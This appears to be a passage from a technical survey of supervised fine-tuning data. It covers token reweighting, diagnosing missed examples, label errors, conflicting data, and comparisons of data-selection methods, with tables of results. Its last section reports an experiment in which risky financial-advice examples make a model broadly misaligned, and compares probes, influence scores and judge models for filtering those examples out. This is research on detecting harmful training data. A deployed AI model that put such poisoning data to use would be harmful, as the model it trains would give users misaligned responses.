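DFT's push on the given token is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The push is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so a model has trouble learning anything it considers improbable. That fits DFT's weak math scores in the table, including a Qwen3-4B score almost 5 points below the original model's. Both Qwen models also learned less math with TALR, which weights each token by its difficulty for the model, than with ordinary SFT.

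*InfoSFT* (2026) also weights tokens by probability, but argues that weights proportional to probability neglect the unlikely tokens a model could learn from an expert's answer. It gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability and reports better results in math, code and reasoning, with less forgetting. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole examples.

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that all these methods use non-negative weights, which can shrink or enlarge the update toward the given token but can't reverse it. If the target answer is wrong, even a good weighting rule only makes the model learn the error more slowly.

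### Corrections the developer wants

Entropy weighting preserves a model's confident predictions whether they are right or wrong. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using EAFT to correct outdated facts. In the hospital example, the new dose would start with a fifteenth of its normal weight. The weight would grow as the model became less confident in the old dose, but if only two doses were possible, it could never exceed 0.23, its value when both are equally likely. In Diao and colleagues' math runs, the loss on low-entropy tokens stayed roughly level throughout training, so the model hardly learned the conflicting ones.

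Their medical experiment might seem to answer the objection. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on medical reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | Medical average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.5 | 78.2 | 76.0 | 72.6 | 86.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 63.3 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| EAFT | 63.9 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 |

EAFT did as well as ordinary SFT in medicine and caused much less forgetting. But ordinary SFT improved the medical average by only 1 point, so EAFT had few successful corrections to block. The averages also mix questions on which the model was firmly wrong with questions it already answered correctly. Scoring the firmly wrong ones separately, as Zhong and colleagues did with their four groups of test questions, would show whether EAFT leaves those errors in place.

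The harm from the resistance depends on what the conflicts are. In the math data, many were names such as "Jayden", rare terms or noise, and a model loses little by failing to learn that a word problem is about Jayden. Failing to learn a new dose could do more harm, and a developer can't use entropy to distinguish between these kinds of conflict.

Entropy weighting also doesn't prevent training on facts the model doesn't know. When Gekhman and colleagues' model gave several different places for Benedict, its probability was presumably spread over many tokens, which would give the answer a high weight. EAFT therefore concentrates training on the kind of unknown fact that Recall Rewrite and UNIT-cut remove. Diao and colleagues did not test whether their models invented more facts. Developers have better evidence for removing claims to limit hallucination and for weighting tokens to preserve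 general skills.

A different score could keep some of the wanted corrections. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a reference model on part of the data, then keeps the tokens whose loss is much lower under the reference model than under the base model. Suppose the base model gives the new dose a probability of 0.05 and the reference model, having seen it in many examples, gives it 0.6. The loss falls from 3.0 to 0.5, so the token is kept. A one-off typing error would remain improbable under both models and be removed. But an error repeated often enough in the training data for the reference model to learn it would score as well as the new dose.

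## Diagnostic studies of why an example is missed

Diagnostic studies inspect the examples a model misses to find out why it misses them. The model may lack a fact, have learned something that contradicts the example or be unable to solve the problem, or the answer key may be wrong. The right treatment depends on the cause, since background reading may supply a missing fact but won't correct a wrong answer key. Agreement scores and entropy weights measure how strongly a model's output conflicts with an example, but they don't identify the cause.

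### Examples a model still misses after training

Xue and colleagues studied the examples that a model still gets wrong after SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models until the training loss converged, then tested each model on its own training data. Many of the training answers were free text, so they turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the training answer as the correct option and several plausible wrong ones. An example counted as unlearned if the model got it wrong in all five attempts.

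Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples were unlearned, meaning that all five answers were wrong. Five independent guesses among four options include at least one correct answer 76% of the time, so most questions on which a model guesses don't count as unlearned. The unlearned examples are therefore probably mostly ones where the model consistently chooses a wrong option. Some of the invented wrong options may also be acceptable answers.

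Xue and colleagues then took the 1,000 most consistently missed examples, sorted them by cause and tried a remedy for each cause:

| Cause | Share of cases | Remedy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the knowledge | 18.7% | Continued pretraining on related texts | 7.9–8.7 |
| The base model holds a contrary belief | 13.2% | Continued pretraining on texts about the disputed facts | 1.6–2.8 |
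| The training data contains contradictions or wrong answers | 14.1% | Remove wrong examples and keep conflicting ones in separate batches | 2.5–2.9 |
| Later training overwrote the example | 17.4% | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from sets the model is forgetting | 1.2–1.5 |
| Training was too short | 14.6% | Add passes until validation results stop improving | 1.8–1.9 |

The shares add up to 78%, which leaves more than a fifth of the cases unexplained. The gains come from different datasets, so they can't be used to determine which remedy is best. Most were also measured on whole test sets. A better test of the diagnoses would apply every remedy to every group of examples and check whether each works best on the group it is meant for.

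The study has no run that simply discards the unlearned examples, so it can't show whether they did any harm during training or whether the model learned something useful from them without ever getting them right.

### Flagging a firm wrong belief

To find contrary beliefs, Xue and colleagues give the base model a multiple-choice version of each example and read off the probability of its chosen option. They flag the example if that option is wrong and its probability exceeds a threshold $T$:

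$$P(y \mid x) > T \quad\text{and}\quad y \neq y_{\text{given}}$$

A threshold of 0.8, for instance, would flag a model that gives the old dose a probability of 0.9, but not one that gives four doses about 0.25 each. The paper doesn't state its threshold, so another team can't reproduce the flagged set.

The 13.2% in the table is based on a different criterion. An example counts as a contrary belief if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' predictions exceeds 0.3. This divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, so it measures how far SFT moved the predictions, and it is small when a belief resists training. If the base model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95 and the correct one 0.05, and SFT shifts these to 0.60 and 0.40, the model is still wrong but the divergence is only about 0.1. The criterion would miss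 this example, so the 13.2% may leave out the beliefs most resistant to training.

### Continued pretraining as a remedy

Continued pretraining means training the base model on more ordinary text before SFT. Xue and colleagues first broke the missed examples into single facts and tested which facts the base model could not produce. For each unfamiliar subject, they collected about 20 background documents from Wikidata, web searches and another language model, leaving out the content of the missed examples. They trained the base model on a mixture of 20% these documents and 80% general text, then repeated the original SFT.

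Longer SFT does little to make up for missing background knowledge. On MedQA, two passes of ordinary SFT taught the model 65.3% of the material it had lacked, and ten passes taught it 66.8%. Continued pretraining followed by SFT taught it 82.1%. Results for law, technology and finance were similar.

The size of the benefit is less clear. The main text reports a 12.5-point gain in MedQA accuracy, but the appendix reports 8.3 points. The paper also doesn't compare the result with a run that used the same amount of unrelated text. Web pages about a missed medical question may well answer test questions on the same topic.

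The extra reading was less effective against contrary beliefs. On MedMCQA, the share of training examples that conflicted with Qwen-7B's confident answers fell from 14.5% to 10.7%, a reduction of about a quarter. Reductions were similar across the other models and datasets.

Continued pretraining can also damage other knowledge. Before applying it to OLMo2-7B, whose pretraining data is public, Xue and colleagues searched that data for the content of 35,000 SFT examples. They found no match for 19.3% and contradictory text for 14.5%, although they searched only the most relevant excerpts and relied on a GPT model's judgment. After continued pretraining, the model's scores fell on all six general benchmarks, including drops of 3.5% on MMLU, 6.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 8.1% on a multilingual version of MMLU. In the main text, they nevertheless describe the OLMo2 results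 as similar to the gains on other models. In the appendix, they suggest that the model is adjusting to new knowledge and may need further tuning, but they report no later recovery.

In the example of the hospital with a new dosing guideline, continued pretraining on documents that explain the change could raise the probability the model assigns to the new dose before SFT begins.

### Wrong answers among the hardest examples

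A model may miss an example because the label is wrong, which more background knowledge would not fix. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) showed how to find likely errors from a model's behavior during training. They used RoBERTa, an older model that they trained to choose labels rather than write text. After each pass over the data, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's label. An example's "confidence" is the average of these probabilities, and its "variability" is their standard deviation. Examples with low values of both are hard to learn, because the model consistently gives their labels a low probability.

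One such example comes from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Jason, unlike Joel, got into a deep financial hole because one of them managed a fortune poorly. The dataset's answer for who managed it poorly is Joel, which is plainly wrong.

To test the idea, the researchers reversed 1% of WinoGrande's labels, retrained the model and found that its confidence on those examples dropped. They used this result to build a simple detector and ran it on the original labels. When two of the researchers rechecked a sample by hand, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%.

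That doesn't justify deleting everything that is hard to learn. Training on only the hardest third of WinoGrande gave 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the full set. On a related test from another source, training on the hardest third gave 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the full set. The detector had flagged only 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples, so nearly all of the hardest third was unflagged.

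Swayamdipta and colleagues also saw a collapse like the one in the KaFT study. When they trained only on the 17% of examples with the highest variability, the model performed at chance. It learned when they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

The method can't use low confidence to distinguish errors from true facts that are unfamiliar to the model. Gekhman and colleagues' model fitted unknown facts much later than known ones, so true but unfamiliar facts would also have low confidence during most of training.

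Detectors based on a model's own predictions can also flag good examples when the model is weak. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, compared cartography with confident learning, which trains models on parts of a dataset and flags labels in the rest that contradict the models' confident predictions. On three Russian datasets, confident learning flagged 3.8% of the largest, 18.4% of the middle one and 35.5% of the smallest. They attribute the last figure to noisy labels, but the model scored only 0.64 out of 1 on that two-class task, which suggests it was wrong about a third of the time.

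Removing the flagged third raised the score to 0.658, the only improvement in six comparisons. The test set has about 290 examples, so the gain is roughly four answers. Removing as many examples at random cut the score to 0.523, so targeted removal was clearly less harmful here. On the two larger datasets, removing nothing worked best.

### How common errors are and how much they matter

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several language models relabel four datasets about factual consistency, then rechecked every label the models disagreed with themselves. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. The true rates could be higher, since they didn't recheck labels that the models agreed with. Removing or reversing the suspect labels in the training data improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%.

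*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the examples it checked from two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a language model checked 40 synthetic training answers and found a clearly false claim in 11. With such a small sample, the true rate could be from 16% to 43%, even if the checker made no mistakes.

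A model can tolerate some errors, but no single limit holds across tasks. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers in three kinds of training data with wrong ones. These are some of the results:

| Task and model | No errors added | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
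| Reading comprehension, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Typing and grammar errors in the prompts did almost no harm, even at 40%. But the Llama-2 scores don't fall steadily as wrong answers increase, so results must vary a lot between runs, and the table can't establish a precise threshold. The errors were also random. The paper cites earlier work in which BERT, another older model, coped well with random errors but much less well with realistic ones, which depend on the content of the example. Errors in a most-missed group also depend on content.

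Reasoning traces are again an exception. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) replaced about 10,000 traces that had wrong final answers with correct ones and found similar general reasoning scores. Language models graded a sample of the traces with wrong answers and judged the intermediate reasoning correct in most of them.

### Keeping a quarter, with and without a check

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, and 250 of the 2,500 most-missed examples are mislabeled. Keeping a random quarter of those 2,500 leaves 625 examples, about 63 of them mislabeled.

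Now suppose a checker catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. Leaving aside any errors in the other 7,500 examples, the options compare as follows:

| Most-missed examples kept | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unchecked | 2,250 | 250 | 2.5% |
| A random quarter, unchecked | 562 | 63 | 0.8% |
| A random quarter, checked | 506 | 13 | 0.2% |
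| All, checked | 2,025 | 50 | 0.5% |

Keeping a random quarter removes correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so a tenth of the remaining answers are still wrong. Checking the whole group leaves fewer wrong answers than keeping an unchecked quarter, and more than three times as many correct ones. If label errors are the main concern, checking is much better than keeping a smaller fraction. KaFT's weight of 0.1 would reduce the influence of the 250 wrong answers to that of about 25, but it would also reduce the influence of the 2,250 correct ones by the same factor.

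The checker in this example rejects 200 wrong answers and 225 correct ones. Since more than half of the rejected answers are correct, it would be better to have a person review all 425 than to delete them.

A wrong-answer share of 0.8% is unlikely to change average accuracy much. It could still matter if several of the 63 errors concern the same drug.

### Examples that contradict each other

Some answers were correct when written but became wrong later. *Overcoming Conflicting Data when Updating a Neural Semantic Parser* (Gaddy, Kouzemtchenko and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in a model that turns spoken requests into commands for a virtual assistant. For example, after a developer adds a command for traffic information, the question "Where is there construction on the highway?" should trigger it, but the old training data assigns such questions to a command for road conditions.

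They simulated five updates of this kind. Each came with 50 newly labeled requests that the update changed and 50 similar ones that it did not, while hundreds or thousands of outdated examples remained in the old data. These are the shares of commands that the model got exactly right:

| Treatment of the old data | Changed requests | Similar but unchanged requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
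| Mix with the new data | 3.1 | 71.2 | 49.9 |
| Drop examples that look outdated | 51.4 | 69.3 | 65.6 |
| Train separate output layers for old and new labels | 65.5 | 65.5 | 69.7 |
| Keep only the main command of examples that look outdated | 68.3 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Relabel everything | 78.4 | 70.0 | 74.7 |

(The last column also includes requests that the update could not affect.)

Mixing the old and new data almost completely prevented the model from learning the update, and repeating the new examples more often barely helped. The problem persisted in a smaller experiment with 50 outdated examples and 200 new ones, where removing the outdated examples raised accuracy on changed requests from 58.6% to 69.8%.

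Gaddy and colleagues trained a classifier on the 100 new labels to decide which old examples to drop. Dropping those examples recovered much of the lost performance, but keeping the part of each example that the developer could easily update worked even better. They replaced the main command with the new one and excluded the rest of the answer from the training loss. This is the same idea as removing unknown claims from a long answer and keeping the rest.

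An agreement score would be a poor filter for this kind of data. The existing model was trained on the old labels, so its predictions match the outdated examples and miss the new ones. A developer who discarded the examples it missed most would be left with the outdated ones. The hospital faces the same risk if its records contain both doses, so it should sort them by date before scoring them.

Xue and colleagues look for contradictions without knowing which examples are newer. They search for pairs of similar examples and ask GPT-4 whether each answer is correct. They remove examples with wrong answers, and if both answers are correct, they put the two examples in separate training batches. Removal alone raised accuracy by 1.4 to 1.5 points, separation alone by 2.1 to 2.2, and both together by 2.5 to 2.9.

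It isn't clear why separation helps so much, since the model still trains on both answers. Similar questions can also have different correct answers, such as a drug's doses for adults and for children. A model needs both examples to learn the distinction, so deleting either would be a mistake.

### Telling the causes apart

No single test identifies the cause of a miss, but several tests together can narrow it down. These are the patterns one would usually expect:

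| Cause | Base model's answers | A stronger model | A reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Varied | Supports the given answer | Supports the given answer |
| Firm contrary belief | The same wrong answer | Supports the given answer | Supports the given answer |
| Problem too hard | Varied | Reaches the given answer more often | Confirms the method, but someone must redo the working |
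| Wrong given answer | Often the same answer | Rejects the given answer | Contradicts the given answer |
| Outdated given answer | Often the same as the given answer | Depends on its training date | Contradicts it if current |

Putting the relevant fact in the prompt can help distinguish a missing fact from a hard problem, which agreement across samples can't do. If the model then answers correctly, it probably lacked the fact or couldn't recall it.

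A model's confidence can't show whether it missed an example because it holds a false belief or because the label is wrong, and low confidence doesn't prove that the label is wrong. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), a network stayed uncertain about mislabeled images during training, but also about a correctly labeled image of a harmless mole. Its predictions were more informative than its uncertainty because they kept contradicting wrong labels but wavered on hard images with correct labels.

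Researchers can often use a stronger model to determine whether the base model or the label is wrong. In Nahum and colleagues' test, 28% to 62% of the disagreements between models and labels were label errors, depending on the dataset. The share rose to over two-thirds when the models were more than 95% confident, but deleting every confident disagreement would still remove many correctly labeled examples.

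The second model also shouldn't be the one that wrote the answers. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained a smaller model to find names in text, using labels from a large language model. When the smaller model missed a name, the large model had made an error in the same place 79% of the time. A checker that tends to make the same errors as the labeler will approve many of them.

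Checking a source is the most reliable test when a clear source exists, but people still miss errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that individual medical annotators often overlooked factual errors that an expert later confirmed. Exam questions are harder to check because they require judgment. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, clinicians' agreement on whether a MedQA label was wrong was 90.5% for questions the model answered correctly and 80.8% for those it missed. For 97 of the 319 MedQA questions in *FindTheFlaws*, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer. The hospital can settle a disputed dose more easily, by checking the current guideline.

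## Head-to-head tests of selection methods for instruction tuning

A person can check a few hundred disputed answers but not a whole pool of instruction data, which may hold millions of examples, so developers score the pool automatically and train on the examples that score best. To compare scoring methods, researchers use each one to select the same amount of data from the same pool, train a model on each selection, and include a random selection of the same size as a baseline. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026), for instance, every run uses the same seed, shuffling order and number of passes, so only the list of chosen examples differs.

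This design shows which list produces the best model, but not why. Two lists of 5,000 examples can differ in topic, length, difficulty and source at once. As in any fixed-size comparison, a method that avoids conflicting examples may win because of the examples that replace them.

### KDS: choosing what the model already agrees with

KDS (knowledge-aware data selection), the method from *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection*, deals with conflict most directly. The pool was 49,000 written questions and answers from medical flashcards and the Wikidoc reference site, and the budget was 5,000. KDS works in four steps:

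1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. A small language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, compares these answers with the given answer and with each other.
3. KDS ranks the examples by agreement, by consistency, or by the sum of the two.
4. Going down the ranking, it skips examples that the model itself rates below 3 out of 5 for quality, and those too similar to one already chosen.

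Agreement is the usual agreement score, here from ten answers. For consistency, KDS groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy $H$ of the groups' shares. On a scale from 0 to 1, this can be written as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 10}$$

One question is where in the kidney about 20% of potassium is reabsorbed. The given answer is the thick ascending limb, but the model named the proximal tubule in some answers and the distal tubule in others. If the ten answers split six to four, agreement is 0 and consistency is 0.71. If all ten named the proximal tubule, consistency would be 1, the same as if all ten were correct. The consistency score is meant for data with missing or unreliable answers, and it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

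Besides leaving out conflicts, KDS also ranks a question the model gets right ten times out of ten above one it gets right only seven, although KaFT and the experiments on unknown facts mostly found questions like the second more useful.

### How the rival methods score an example

KDS had four rivals. The best known uses instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) introduced:

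$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{average loss on the answer, given the prompt}}{\text{average loss on the answer alone}}$$

(Some versions instead divide perplexities, which are the exponentials of these losses.) If the prompt cuts the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, IFD is 0.25. A value near 1 means the prompt hardly helps the model predict the answer. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores but discards any that score above 1. High-IFD groups contain storytelling and explanations, while low-IFD groups contain simple tasks such as correcting punctuation.

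This kind of difficulty differs from conflict. A story gets a high score because many different stories would fit the prompt. Suppose instead that an answer consists only of a drug's new dose, and the model gives that dose a probability of 0.10 without the question but only 0.02 with it, because the question makes it expect the old dose. The losses are 2.3 and 3.9, so IFD is 1.7 and the method discards the example. IFD can therefore favor open-ended examples while removing some of the examples that most contradict the model.

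The other three rivals work as follows:

- AlpaGasus asks a strong language model to grade each answer and keeps the best grades.
- DEITA uses one trained scorer for the complexity of the prompt and another for the quality of the answer, then skips near-duplicates.
- 3DS filters out irrelevant examples, then uses the model's understanding of the instruction, its confidence and its correctness to find examples of suitable difficulty.

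### KDS against its rivals

These are the average scores on the medical tests after training on 5,000 examples:

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.41 | 48.87 | 53.05 |
| All 49,000 examples | 47.02 | 50.49 | 54.74 |
| Random | 48.05 | 49.98 | 54.74 |
| AlpaGasus | 48.15 | 50.63 | 54.98 |
| IFD | 48.21 | 49.23 | 54.75 |
| DEITA | 48.01 | 49.64 | 53.99 |
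| 3DS | 47.99 | 49.65 | 54.20 |
| KDS (agreement and consistency) | 49.87 | 51.40 | 55.61 |

(The averages are all a sixth too low, because the paper adds up five scores and divides by six. The ranking is unaffected.)

KDS beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The other methods beat random selection in only 5 of 12 comparisons, and never by more than 0.65 points. However, the KDS team ran all the methods and had more reason to tune its own.

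Three-quarters of KDS's lead over random selection on LLaMA-3-8B comes from PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. Its PubMedQA score fell from 74.8% to 68.4% after training on random examples and rose to 76.6% with KDS. The abstract contains the evidence, so the gain is weak evidence of greater medical knowledge. The model trained on IFD's selection scored 75.6%, which suggests that a model can avoid the drop without training on the examples it agrees with most. On Qwen2.5-7B, KDS's lead was more even across the tests.

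An ablation on LLaMA-3-8B, which removes parts of the method in turn, shows what the agreement score contributes:

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 48.05 |
| Quality and diversity filters only | 48.52 |
| Consistency only | 48.60 |
| Agreement only | 49.09 |
| Consistency with both filters | 49.25 |
| Agreement with both filters | 49.83 |
| Agreement and consistency with both filters | 49.87 |

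The filters alone gained 0.47 points over random selection, and the agreement score added another 1.31. Adding consistency as well made almost no difference.

The KDS experiment supports preferring high-agreement examples when there are plenty to choose from. It never adds low-agreement examples back to the selection, so it can't test KaFT's argument for keeping a fraction of them.

In the closest comparison, the averages of models trained on high-scoring and low-scoring examples differed by 2.63 points. That is far less than the collapse in the KaFT study, perhaps because the training answers here are written out instead of multiple-choice. The measured gap also depends on the judge that compares the answers. The gap shrank to 0.54 points with the smallest judge, which was right on 79 of 100 hand-labeled pairs, compared with 89 for the largest.

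Fine-tuning increased hallucination even when examples were selected to avoid conflict with the model's knowledge. On Med-HALT, a test that includes fake medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 38.2% after training on random examples and to 42.2% after training on examples selected by KDS's agreement score. Accuracy was 41.7% with AlpaGasus, which selects examples without regard to the model's knowledge. In Chinese finance, KDS scored 49.5, compared with 48.6 for random selection and 47.8 for the full dataset.

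### Are difficult examples good teachers?

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, score an example by how much it helps with other examples. For each candidate, they choose a varied set of related, demanding examples as probes. They measure the IFD of each probe $b$ twice, once alone and once with candidate $i$ in the prompt as a worked example:

$$\text{influence}_{i \to b} = \text{IFD}(b) - \text{IFD}(b \mid i)$$

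If the candidate lowers a probe's IFD from 0.8 to 0.6, its influence on that probe is 0.2. The final score is a weighted average over the probes, with more weight on those that resemble the candidate less.

They then ranked two datasets by difficulty and by influence. The top tenths of the two rankings had only 10% of their examples in common on one dataset and 14% on the other. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% by chance, so the hardest examples were hardly more likely than others to be among the best demonstrations. Over the whole datasets, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.26. (The paper's abstract calls the relationship negative, but these correlations are positive.)

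An example that helps in a prompt may not help in training, so Han and Huang also trained models on the best-scoring tenth of the data. A judge model compared their responses with those of a model trained on all the data. On a scale where 1 means as many wins as losses, their method scored between 1.17 and 1.31 across two models and two datasets. Selecting by IFD gave scores within 0.02 of these each time, although the two methods probably selected few of the same examples. The datasets may be so redundant that many different tenths work well. Training on a random tenth would have tested this, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

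A medical experiment compared influence-based selection with a random baseline that used 30% of the data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.0% on MedQA with influence-based selection and 29.5% with random selection. But 29.5% is close to guessing, so training on the random subset may have damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all. With Mistral-7B, the gap was only 2.5 points.

### Random selection in large pools

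Much of the early evidence for selection methods came from small, uniform datasets. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods on two larger pools of one million and more than 440,000 examples. It selected 10,000 examples with each method and made five random selections for comparison.

No method consistently beat random selection by more than a point. IFD scored below the random average in all four combinations of model and pool, and below the worst random selection in three. It tended to choose very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens in one pool.

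The five random selections also differed from each other. For Llama3-8B on the larger pool, they scored between 51.6 and 54.0. A study that makes only one random selection could therefore find a 2-point gain or loss by chance. KDS seems to have made only one, which is a reason for caution about its results.

Xia and colleagues report that none of the methods was significantly better than random selection, but their statistical test was weak. They pooled scores from very different benchmarks, some near 35% and others above 80%, and this spread would hide a real improvement of one or two points.

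Grouping the examples by topic and taking the longest from each group did beat all five random selections for Llama3-8B on both pools, but it didn't do the same for Qwen2-7B. Ten thousand long examples also contain much more text than ten thousand random ones, so the selections had the same number of examples but not the same amount of text.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, went further, with a pool of 5.8 million examples. These are Llama-2-7B's average scores on seven tests:

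| Method | 10,000 from a pool of 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

(In the first two columns, the methods that compare examples with a target task made a separate selection for each test.)

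Choosing the examples with the highest loss, those to which the base model assigns the lowest probability, was much worse than choosing at random. Choosing examples with mid-range loss was also worse than random, even though examples of medium difficulty did well in more uniform datasets. In a mixed pool, loss probably depends as much on the kind of text as on what the model has learned. Ivison and colleagues found that selecting by loss and selecting by IFD score each took too much data from particular sources.

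RDS+ selects the training examples whose internal representations in the model are closest to those of a few sample questions from the target tasks. It doesn't measure difficulty or conflict. It beat random selection at every size tested, but the sample questions give it information about the tests, and its success depends on how suitable they are. With general chat prompts as the samples for a newer pool, it scored 67.3, compared with 74.7 for random selection.

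Comparisons also need to specify how the random baseline was sampled. At 326,000 examples, a random sample balanced across sources scored 3 points higher than one that kept the pool's source proportions.

### Why the advantage shrinks with the budget

As the budget approaches the size of the pool, every method ends up choosing nearly the same examples. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage over random selection can fade much earlier. In its comparison of budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, random selection was often weaker at small budgets but matched many methods at larger ones.

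Their strongest measure of similarity was LESS, which estimates an example's influence from gradients. A small update on training example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on a target question $q$ by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla \ell(q) \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

Training on $z$ therefore helps with $q$ if the two gradients point in similar directions. LESS compares only the directions, so a large gradient doesn't raise a conflicting example's score. Such an example is useful if training on it moves the model toward the right answers on the target task.

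LESS predicted loss on the target questions well, but lower loss didn't always mean better test scores. With a different pool of examples, simpler measures matched or beat LESS on the tests, and no selection method was consistently best.

Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the selection closest to the target can improve on a random one. The leading term that depends on the budget $B$ is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data. They plot it with $d = 8{,}192$, where raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers the term by only 0.04%, too little to explain the shrinkage they observed. With 8 dimensions, it would fall by 31%. They suggest that the effective number of dimensions may be much lower than 8,192, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

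Papers on newer methods still report gains. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its method beat the best rival by about 1–3% at a budget of 10,000 examples. The gains were largest in noisy pools, where there is more to remove.

### Coverage of rare topics

Random selection roughly preserves a pool's mix of topics, while selecting by difficulty score can favor a few of them. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) compared five difficulty scores with random selection on three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best.

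They then grouped the examples by the model's internal representations and compared each selection's mix of groups with the full dataset's. Selections with a more similar mix gave higher accuracy, and the rank correlation between accuracy and distance from the full dataset's mix ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. But these correlations combine selections of different sizes. Larger selections tend to have both a more similar mix and higher accuracy, so some of the correlation is the effect of more data.

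Their own method divides the pool into as many groups as the budget allows and takes one example from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, it did about as well as random selection. It had more success on 50,000 examples from TÜLU 3, a varied instruction dataset. With 5% of these, it scored 62.6% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% for random selection. On a Python programming test, it scored 31.8%, compared with 36.5% for random selection. With 25%, it led on programming by 2.7 points, although training on all 50,000 examples was better still.

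Pandia and colleagues also tried taking the example with the highest perplexity from each group. This did not improve results and made them worse at small budgets, so poor coverage can't be the only problem with difficulty scores.

Xia and colleagues found a similar result when they used four scoring methods to select examples within topic groups. The weakest method improved by 3 to 5 points, but all four still performed worse than the average for random selection on both models. Better topic coverage can offset some of the harm from a poor score without making the score useful for selection.

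Random selection can miss rare topics. Suppose 40 of 50,000 examples concern one dangerous drug interaction. A random 5% will contain two of them on average, and none at all 13% of the time. A method that favors agreement could do worse, because a model is most likely to lack knowledge of rare topics, and all 40 examples might score too low to be selected. One remedy is to give each topic its own share of the budget. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) does something similar, adjusting each capability's share to how much the model needs to learn. In its comparison with 10,000 examples on Qwen2.5-7B, this adaptive method did best and random selection came second.

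### Removing examples tagged with a behavior

Filtering works only if removing the right examples changes what a model learns. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tested this with behaviors instead of facts. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviors, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each behavior, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

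For most behaviors, removing the examples most associated with the behavior reduced it no more than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% most associated with such wording didn't make the model use it less. Deleting all the bold markers from the training text didn't make the model use bold less often either. Refusal was the main exception, since removing the examples responsible for it made the model refuse less often.

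The detection methods had worked well in an easier test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless ones, and then removed half of the mixture:

| Method for choosing what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 71% | 12.2% |
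| Change in internal activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe on internal activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

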